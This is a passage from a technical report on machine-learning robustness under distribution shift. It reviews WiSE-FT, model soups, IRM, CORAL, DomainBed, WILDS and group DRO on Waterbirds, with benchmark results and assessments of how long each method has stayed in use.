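Full fine-tuning sometimes does better than linear probing. This happened on ImageNet-V2 and on CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, and Kumar and colleagues found that it can also happen when the pretrained features are poor. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest out-of-distribution robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Some of those domains, such as infographics and quick drawings, are far from ordinary photographs, so frozen features may have suited them badly. That explanation is a guess, but it would fit Kumar and colleagues' finding about poor features.

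### WiSE-FT: averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues' repair leaves fine-tuning as it is and changes the model afterwards. WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning) has two steps. A developer first fine-tunes the zero-shot model, with weights θ₀, to get a model with weights θ₁. The developer then averages each weight with its counterpart:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here α ranges from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. Trying another α requires no further training. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when there is no reason to prefer another value.

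At α = 0.5, WiSE-FT was more accurate than both the zero-shot model and the fully fine-tuned model on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. Its average accuracy under shift was 8.3 points higher than the fully fine-tuned model's and 3.5 points higher than the zero-shot model's. Choosing the best α for each test set after seeing the results would have raised that average by about half a point. On six further shifts, including satellite photographs and video frames, WiSE-FT gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lost at most 0.3 points on data like that used for fine-tuning.

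Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a model no better than guessing. WiSE-FT works because the fine-tuned weights θ₁ started at the zero-shot weights θ₀, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues explain the gains most clearly when only the final layer changes, since averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. When the models disagree, the average tends to follow the more confident one, which is the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model under distribution shift. They don't explain why averaging all the layers works so well.

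WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task. For models without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) combines WiSE-FT with LP-FT by averaging the linear-probing model with the LP-FT model.

### Model soups and model merging

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version with the best validation score and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) average the weights of these versions instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the best version and tries the others from most to least accurate, keeping each one only if the averaged model's accuracy on held-out data doesn't drop.

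They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times. The best single version scored 80.4% on ImageNet and averaged 47.8% over the five shifted sets. The uniform soup scored 80.0% and 51.5%, and the greedy soup 81.0% and 50.8%. The second-best single version was half a point behind the best on ImageNet but four points behind under shift, so ImageNet accuracy was again a poor guide to how a fine-tuned model would do on the shifted sets. The headline result was on ImageNet itself, where a greedy soup made from versions of a much larger model reached 90.94%, just above the previous record of 90.88%.

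Weight averaging therefore came only partly from robustness research. Averaging the weights an optimizer passes through during training is decades old, and other researchers had used it to improve neural networks by 2018. Researchers outside robustness had also found that models fine-tuned from the same starting point can be connected by a path through weight space along which error stays low. WiSE-FT added the idea of averaging a fine-tuned model with its own pretrained version. It was developed to solve a robustness problem, and its benefits were shown on robustness test sets. Model soups used the same test sets and shared several authors with WiSE-FT, but it was meant to improve accuracy as much as robustness.

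Model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one, often to pool their skills, came only partly from robustness research. Wortsman and colleagues cite a method by Matena and Raffel that weights each parameter by its estimated importance, and note that their experiments did not include distribution shift.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the WiSE-FT formula to language models fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. As fine-tuning continues, the models' answers become less varied but are more often right on the first attempt. Averaging with the pretrained weights was meant to keep both the variety and the accuracy. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data than reinforcement learning that started from either an early or a late version.

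*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) presents a method that trains several small add-on networks for a frozen model, averages their outputs and merges the networks into one. Roschkowski tests the method on four of the ImageNet shift sets.

### More pretraining data, larger losses

Studies before 2024 mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on the shifted sets. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, made the shifted sets into training data as well. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, has eight sets: ImageNet-V2, -A, -R, -Sketch and -C, ObjectNet, and two sets that turn ImageNet pictures into cartoons and drawings. The researchers fine-tune a model on one set, test it on the other seven, and repeat this for every set. The score for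 fine-tuning on set i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

RIᵢ = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − A_pre⁽ʲ⁾)

Here n is the number of test sets, Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on set j, and A_pre⁽ʲ⁾ is the pretrained model's accuracy on it. This is Taori and colleagues' relative robustness, averaged over the test sets.

For a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy under shift by 1.3 points, LP-FT by 2.3 and WiSE-FT by 3.6. A soup that included two models trained with penalties against forgetting did best, at 3.9. A model first pretrained on LAION-2B, about two billion web images with captions, was the most accurate of the five models on five of the eight sets before fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning reduced its accuracy under shift so sharply that it fell below models pretrained on far smaller datasets. The same drop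 occurred after pretraining on 400 million LAION images, but not on 100 million. Linear probing worked best for the LAION-2B model.

Hwang and colleagues used small fine-tuning sets and limit their claim to that case. The supervised models they tested didn't collapse, so the cause may be CLIP-style training combined with scale, rather than rich data alone. In the main experiments, every model had already been trained on ImageNet, so the LAION-2B model may have lost some robustness before the benchmark began. Three of the sets are also altered copies of the same ImageNet validation images. A model fine-tuned on one has therefore already seen versions of the images in the other two.

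ImageNet-RIB also fine-tunes models on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, despite the restrictions on training with them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the restrictions, but they are measuring what a model forgets, so they do not need the images to be unseen.

The loss also occurs outside classification. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) took a model trained on varied scans and fine-tuned it on each of four new datasets. Each time, the model improved on the new dataset and got worse on all the others.

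### Measurements from 2026

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) repeats the comparison with a mid-sized CLIP model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -Sketch and -R from 62.6% to 60.4%, while WiSE-FT raised it to 66.6%. Three other methods, FLYP, TPGM and SPD, scored between 64.7% and 65.5%. On ImageNet-A, all four methods scored below the zero-shot model's 50.1%, and under adversarial attacks their accuracy was practically zero.

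The ordinary fine-tuned model in that comparison scored 65.6% on ImageNet-R. Kumar and colleagues' version, with the same architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, scored 52.4%. The details of fine-tuning therefore matter a great deal, and part of the gain reported for a repair depends on how carefully researchers fine-tuned the baseline.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the zero-shot model. This kind of network breaks a representation down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved 19% of those features and WiSE-FT preserved 43%. This agrees with the view that fine-tuning damages what the model learned in pretraining. But keeping the original features can't fully explain robustness, because WiSE-FT models often do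 better under distribution shift than zero-shot models, which have all of them.

To fix this, Morelli and colleagues propose SAE-FT, which adds a penalty when an image activates features that it did not activate in the zero-shot model. The fine-tuned model can still give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint" when it identifies a fire engine, but the penalty discourages new features. They report that SAE-FT matches or beats the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions, and that a plain penalty on any change to the representation recovers most of the robustness.

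Researchers still use the old test sets for this work. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ImageNet-A, -R, -Sketch and ObjectNet among its standard benchmarks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which concerns adversarial robustness, also uses all four, but gives the model a prompt about artistic renderings for ImageNet-R and one about sketches for ImageNet-Sketch. This is a reasonable way to use a CLIP-type model, but the prompts provide information about the kind of shift, which the classifiers of 2019 could not take as input.

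LP-FT and WiSE-FT succeeded where most earlier robustness methods had failed, probably because their task was easier. They only have to preserve an ability that the model gained in pretraining, whereas AugMix and PAR had to produce one that the training data did not supply. Their success is evidence that robustness methods can last, but it is little evidence about the methods of 2017 to 2021, because Kumar, Wortsman and their co-authors designed LP-FT and WiSE-FT for pretrained models.

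### Survival grades

- ImageNet-A, -R, -Sketch and ObjectNet: reused for another purpose, in addition to their original one. Researchers now also use them to measure what fine-tuning destroys. The 2026 studies extend ObjectNet's earlier grade, which rested on evidence from 2023.
- Effective robustness: in use for its original purpose. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of fine-tuned vision transformers, uses it as the outcome measure and fixed a threshold of one percentage point in advance.
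- LP-FT: in use for its original purpose as of 2024, mainly as a baseline for newer methods.
- WiSE-FT: in use for its original purpose, and reused for another in language models. Studies from 2026 still compare new methods with it, though this is evidence of use by researchers and not by companies.
- Model soups: in use for their original purpose as of 2024, and the ancestor of Soup-Adapters.

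## DomainBed and WILDS: ordinary training as the test of special methods

Most of the training methods in the earlier sections use images from a single source. In domain generalization, the setting of the hospital example, a developer usually has training images from several sources, called domains or environments, and knows which source each image came from. The differences between the sources give some indication of which patterns vary from place to place and which are stable.

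Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the goal as finding a model f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

R_OOD(f) = maxₑ Rₑ(f)

Here Rₑ(f) is the model's average loss in environment e. The maximum is over every possible environment, including those that supplied no training data. Nobody can calculate this maximum, so each method has to assume that something stays constant across environments and try to learn it. In unsupervised domain adaptation, an easier problem, the developer also has unlabelled examples from the new environment.

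### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that the features a model should rely on have the same relation to the label everywhere. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them, which suggests that a model should ignore it. Ordinary training mixes the two sets of photographs and so loses the information about how they differ.

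Arjovsky and colleagues work through an example with numbers. A quantity X₁ helps to cause Y, and Y helps to cause X₂:

- X₁ is noise with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus more noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y after training in two environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. A least-squares model that uses both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. If a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, this model's predictions become absurd. A model that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, and its predictions stay accurate whatever happens to X₂.

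The stable model, which uses only X₁, has a mean squared error of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A model that uses only X₂ has an error of just under 1 in both, so the stable model looks much worse when judged by training results alone.

Other approaches fail on this example. Ordinary training (ERM) relies mostly on X₂. Minimizing the loss in the worst training environment amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the losses, so this also relies on X₂. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in every environment would rule out X₁, because its variance differs between environments.

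IRM splits a model into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them. It minimizes the total loss under a constraint:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

Each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty:

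minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. If a slightly larger or smaller output would lower the loss in an environment, the penalty for that environment is positive. In the example, a model that predicts a · X₂ does best with a = 0.952 in one environment and a = 0.976 in the other, so no single value of a makes both penalties zero. A model that predicts X₁ has no penalty in either environment.

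Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a representation that satisfies the constraint in the training environments also satisfies it in new ones if those environments are numerous and varied enough. The number of training environments needed grows with the size of the representation. They have no such guarantee for neural networks, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

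"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on an image dataset called Colored MNIST. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, and then a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training (ERM) scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, well below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, and a model that saw only grey digits scored 73.0% in the test.

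### CORAL

CORAL (correlation alignment) is older and rests on a simpler idea, which is to make the features from different sources statistically alike. A classifier trained on one source should then also work on another. *Deep CORAL* (2016) built the idea into neural networks for unsupervised domain adaptation. As *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) sets it out, the loss for one layer of features is

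L = L_class + λ · (1 / 4d²) · ‖C_S − C_T‖²

where L_class is the usual classification loss and d is the number of features. C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the features for the labelled source and the unlabelled target. They record how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The last factor adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The classification loss is needed because features that are always zero would match perfectly and be useless.

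Domain generalization has no target data, so researchers apply the penalty between the training domains instead, and usually match the averages of the features as well. If hospitals differ only in their stains, this should teach the network to ignore the stain. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL captures only averages of products of two features and may miss more complicated structure. Arjovsky and colleagues make a more basic objection, that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers than the others, its features ought to differ, and removing that difference may remove useful information about the disease.

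### DomainBed: equal conditions for nine algorithms

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalization algorithms, tested on different datasets with different networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and CORAL, under the same conditions. Both had also co-written the 2019 IRM paper. Their software, DomainBed, included seven datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, either coloured or rotated. VLCS combines several photograph collections, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs taken by cameras in different places. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with other styles, such as sketches and clip art.

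For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for every domain. They tuned every algorithm equally, trying 20 random combinations of settings for each. They ran the whole study three times, with new random settings, starting weights and data splits, so that they would not mistake a lucky search for a better algorithm. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

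Choosing among the 20 trained versions is harder here than in ordinary machine learning. A developer normally keeps the version that does best on held-out data like the test data, but in domain generalization no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some researchers didn't explain how they had chosen their settings and may have used the test data. The two argued that an algorithm is incomplete until its makers specify how to choose its settings, and compared three ways of choosing them. The table gives accuracy in percent on the hidden domains.

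| How the settings were chosen | ERM, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any model selection method. Selecting models on test-domain data raised ERM's average by almost two points. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test domain and the baseline on the training domains could therefore report a clear improvement even if the new method was no better than ERM.

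IRM's results on Colored MNIST show the same effect more strongly. When settings were chosen using test-domain data, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points on this dataset, which was designed for it. Without such data, the advantage disappeared. In held-out images from the training environments, colour is linked to the label just as it is in the training images, so a model that relies on colour scores 80% to 90% on them, while a model that ignores colour scores at most 75%. Choosing settings by that score therefore favours those where IRM has the least effect. Even with test-domain data, IRM beat ERM on average only because of Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

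DomainBed's ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the nine algorithms, because DomainBed used strong data augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than most earlier work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz said the result did not refute earlier papers, since some competing methods might also improve with these techniques.

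### The negative result as a product of research

Carefully tuned ordinary training had already matched most of the special algorithms in DomainBed before CLIP existed.

The negative finding was also useful to later researchers. *ERM++* (2023) lists methods built on DomainBed's tuned ERM, including MIRO and SWAD, and credits the baseline with advancing the field. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that DomainBed showed earlier gains to have come largely from inconsistent evaluation. That conclusion is stronger than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's own claim. Their experiments support it for the algorithms they ran themselves, and less directly for the thirty or so others whose published scores they only collected.

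Better ordinary training surpassed DomainBed's 2020 baseline within a few years. *ERM++*, from 2023, adds further improvements to ordinary training while keeping DomainBed's default settings, and reports that it outperforms DomainBed's ERM by 15% with vision transformers, a newer kind of network. A method that beat the 2020 baseline might not beat the 2023 one, but the rule of comparing new methods with well-tuned ordinary training still applied. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* applies this rule to models that combine several types of input. Its benchmark fixes the networks, data splits, settings and way of choosing models for nine methods and six datasets.

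### WILDS: shifts from real use

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether some of DomainBed's datasets were realistic. They pointed out that the easiest way to build a cartoon classifier would be to collect and label a few cartoons, and they suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues published later that year, includes such a test as Camelyon17, the tumour dataset described at the start of this report.

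WILDS has ten datasets, which Koh and colleagues chose and adapted with experts in each field. iWildCam has about 203,000 photographs from 323 cameras triggered by passing animals. The model must identify which of 182 species appears in photographs from cameras that were not in the training data, where the lighting, background and mix of animals differ. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. FMoW has about 524,000 satellite images with 62 categories of building or land use. Models train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 or later, and the score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

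Koh and colleagues trained ERM, CORAL and IRM on nine of the datasets, and the table shows results for six of them. Each row uses its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and task | ERM, familiar data | ERM, shifted data | CORAL, shifted data | IRM, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| FMoW: land use, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
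| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells, new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: laboratory results for molecules, new structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| Py150: code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, worst-scoring group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

ERM lost about 16 points on both iWildCam and FMoW. Harder test images don't explain the loss on FMoW, because the comparison score of 48.6 comes from a model that was also tested on later images but had some images from the later years in its training data. CORAL beat ERM on two of the nine datasets, and IRM beat it on one. CORAL's lead on iWildCam was 1.8 points, only slightly more than the variation between repeated ERM runs. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues attribute both methods' gains to their implementation, which showed the model more examples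 from the rare groups, rather than to the penalties. Group DRO, which the next section covers, did best on that dataset, with 70.0%.

Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy. They left out real shifts that caused little loss, such as driving scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews from new users, so WILDS is not evidence of how often shifts do harm in practice. This choice should have favoured the special methods by leaving them plenty of room to improve on ERM, but they still mostly failed to do so. WILDS also supplies a separate validation set with a similar shift, such as photographs from a third group of cameras. Koh and colleagues used it to tune the penalties, which should also have helped the special methods.

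The WILDS team remained optimistic about special methods, partly because the ones they tested had been designed for other problems. CORAL, for example, was meant for cases with unlabelled target data. For a second version of the benchmark, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets and tested methods that use such data, including ones that match feature distributions. They describe these methods' success on WILDS as limited, so the lack of unlabelled data was at most part of the problem.

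### Pretrained models on WILDS

CLIP did well on many datasets in the earlier sections without any training on the task, but on WILDS it does worse than networks trained on the task. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a mid-sized CLIP model scored 50.1% on Camelyon17 zero-shot, no better than guessing, compared with 70.3% for the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues had trained on the other hospitals. It scored below 15 on iWildCam and below 17 on FMoW, about half the 2021 ERM scores or less.

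Fine-tuning changes this. On iWildCam photographs from new cameras, Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a list of published results, gives these macro F1 scores:

- 46.0 for a large vision transformer trained with FLYP, a fine-tuning method that keeps CLIP's task of matching images with texts
- 43.3 for a model soup of large transformers
- 41.4 for a large transformer trained with ERM
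- 38.5 for PNASNet, an older convolutional network, trained with ERM
- 34.6 for CORAL combined with a newer technique called SDG

ERM with a better network gained 10 points over the 2021 baseline, and the best fine-tuning method added less than 5 more. The list doesn't include CORAL on a large transformer, so we can't tell whether CORAL would help there. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar cameras may remain even though the best score is close to the 47.0 that the 2021 baseline reached on familiar cameras, because larger models usually do better on familiar cameras too. The WILDS website still offers the data and lists the version with unlabelled data as its latest update. Wizwand's timeline ends in August 2023, so we can't tell from these scores which method leads now.

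In 2026, Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on iWildCam and FMoW. Their method, SAE-FT, scored best under distribution shift on both, though a simple penalty on changes to the representation matched it on FMoW. WiSE-FT, which averages the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, improved accuracy more on in-distribution data than under shift. It worked best when the fine-tuned weights made up 80% of the average on iWildCam and 90% on FMoW. The zero-shot model had little accuracy to preserve on either dataset.

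Wildlife recognition in new regions is also hard outside WILDS. In *WildIng* (2026), an unmodified CLIP model scored 39.1% and 34.7% on two test sets of animal photographs. Adding a small network trained on a different set of images lowered CLIP's scores to 27.5% and 16.2%. WildIng's method scored 50.1% and 40.0%.

### Objections to the benchmarks

Domain generalization requires an unseen test domain, but pretraining makes it hard to know whether a domain is unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the problem doesn't mention pretrained weights, although DomainBed's main experiments fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, explains that anyone who starts from a pretrained model is also indirectly using all of its training data. For CLIP, that data includes large numbers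 of cartoons and sketches, which are domains that DomainBed holds out for testing.

The objection is stronger against DomainBed's mixtures of artistic styles than against WILDS. CLIP's low zero-shot scores on tissue slides, satellite images and camera-trap photographs suggest that web pretraining does not cover them well. The scores don't prove that these domains are unseen, because CLIP could also score low if it had seen such images but rarely with useful captions.

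The textbook also calls benchmarking domain generalization "contradictory", because every researcher who evaluates a method on the hidden domain learns something about that domain. ImageNet-V2 showed little harm from years of reusing ImageNet's test images, but ImageNet models differed by large margins. On DomainBed, CORAL and ERM differed by 0.2 points, so even slight tuning to the test domains could change which one appears better.

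A more serious objection is that the benchmarks may not contain the problem IRM was designed to solve. IRM tries to remove patterns that help in training but mislead elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that, for many datasets, accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy under shift. Such patterns probably play little part in those datasets, so a method that discards information has little to gain and could lose accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the domain changes the relation between image and label.

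Even Colored MNIST shows the problem only with some sets of domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a fourth domain to the usual three. Every baseline did much worse on the reversed domain than on the others when the new domain had the usual relation between colour and label, but the gap shrank considerably when the new domain reversed the relation too. When the training set includes both relations, even an ordinary model learns not to rely on colour. Varied web data may help for a similar reason, which would explain why the problem IRM addressed seems less urgent for web-trained models.

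The paper that introduced IRM partly anticipated this. It ends with a dialogue in which two students conclude that ERM should do well when people label the images, because people label a cow the same way wherever it stands. They expect invariance to help more when labels come from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray image. WILDS has datasets of this kind. The label is the treatment the cells received in RxRx1, the outcome of laboratory tests in OGB-MolPCBA, and a measure of wealth from household surveys in PovertyMap, where models estimate wealth from satellite images. IRM did worse than ERM on all three, by a wide margin on the first two. RxRx1 isn't an ideal test, because every training batch contains every treatment once, so there is no misleading link between batch and treatment like the one between colour and label. IRM may also have failed because its penalty is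 hard to optimize. Having too few environments doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since IRM scored half as much as ERM on iWildCam, which has more than 200 training cameras.

### Replies from researchers who still work on the methods

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* acknowledges that research on domain generalization "mostly came to a halt" once web-trained models arrived. It still considers the problem unsolved, because CLIP models trained on a single domain do about as well on other domains as ImageNet models do. It proposes making domain generalization a central benchmark again for new architectures and training objectives.

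*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that a diverse mix of training domains was critical to CLIP's performance on unseen domains. But adding a domain to the training data didn't always help the model recognize new classes in that domain. For example, a CLIP model trained on sketches of some objects may still fail on sketches of others. This is an argument for methods that improve how a model combines what it has learned.

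*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tests CLIP on data less like its training data. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that were further from ImageNet. The researchers also made CLIP forget certain domains, to imitate a model that had never seen them, and concluded that genuinely unseen data require new fine-tuning methods. They don't recommend going back to methods like CORAL, because they think forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between domains could destroy useful features it learned from them. Their own method makes CLIP more aware of the domain and then separates the domain information from the classification.

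These replies give good reasons to think the problem is still open, but much less reason to think the methods of 2016 to 2020 will solve it.

### Survival grades

- DomainBed: in use for its original purpose as of 2023, when *ERM++* followed its training procedure, and the ancestor of a current practice in the multimodal benchmark from 2026.
- Rule of comparing new methods with a tuned baseline: in use for its original purpose. Of everything in this case, it depends least on a particular model or dataset.
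- WILDS: in use for its original purpose, and reused for another. Morelli and colleagues still test robustness on it, while *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) uses several of its datasets to study how image generators adapt to new data. The evidence for current activity on its leaderboard is thin.
- IRM: ancestor of a current line of theoretical research. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the idea to data without labels, after earlier Bayesian and other variants. None of the recent fine-tuning results above use it.
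- CORAL: reused for another purpose as of 2023. Its makers designed it for adapting to unlabelled data from a known target, and researchers later used it in domain generalization as a baseline and as a component of newer methods.

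## Waterbirds and group DRO: a method that found other work

IRM and CORAL are designed to learn features that stay reliable in every environment. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) has the simpler aim of minimizing the highest loss among groups of training data that the developer defines. Its best-known test is Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs.

### Birds on the wrong background

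A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most of the training data but has nothing to do with what defines the label, like the grass behind the cows. To study one under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in one existing collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

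In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and about 184 show a landbird on water. A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in those two groups.

Average accuracy would hide this failure, so Sagawa and her co-authors also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, which gives enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them reliably. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

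They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that started from pretrained weights. With ordinary training (ERM), it averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. They found similar gaps on two other datasets:

- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the model has to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training averaged 94.8%, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, which is worse than guessing between the two hair colours.
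- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. A fine-tuned BERT model averaged 82.5%, with a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

A group of 56 images hardly affects the average loss. Group DRO instead looks for the model weights θ that solve

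minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on the training examples in group g. The developer has to know which group each training example belongs to, but doesn't need this for test examples.

An earlier algorithm for this problem picked out the group with the worst loss at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and shift the weights gradually:

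q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η · L_h)

The step size η controls how fast the group weights change. An ordinary training step then updates the model on the weighted loss Σ q_g · L_g. In the published algorithm, each step draws an example from one group and raises that group's weight before rescaling the weights. The formula above does the same for all groups at once.

The table works through one update for three groups with equal starting weights. The losses are invented, and η is 1.

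| Group | Weight before | Loss | exp(loss) | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.33 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.61 |

In the next training step, group C accounts for 61% of the weight instead of a third. Suppose this lowers C's loss to 0.4, while the losses of A and B rise to 0.3 and 0.6. Group B now has the highest loss, but after a second update the weights of A, B and C are 0.15, 0.26 and 0.59, so C still has the largest. Each group's weight depends on all its losses so far, which keeps the weight from jumping between groups at every step.

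Group DRO can help even when the groups aren't exactly right. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularization

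A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly. Every group's loss is then close to zero, exp(η · L_g) is close to 1, and the group weights stop changing. The network has minimized both the average loss and the worst-group loss, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. The network still does badly on new images from the rare groups, because it has memorized their few training examples.

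Regularization limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues either penalized large network weights much more heavily than usual (for Waterbirds, the penalty was 10,000 times the standard value) or stopped training early, after a single pass through the images. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
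|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

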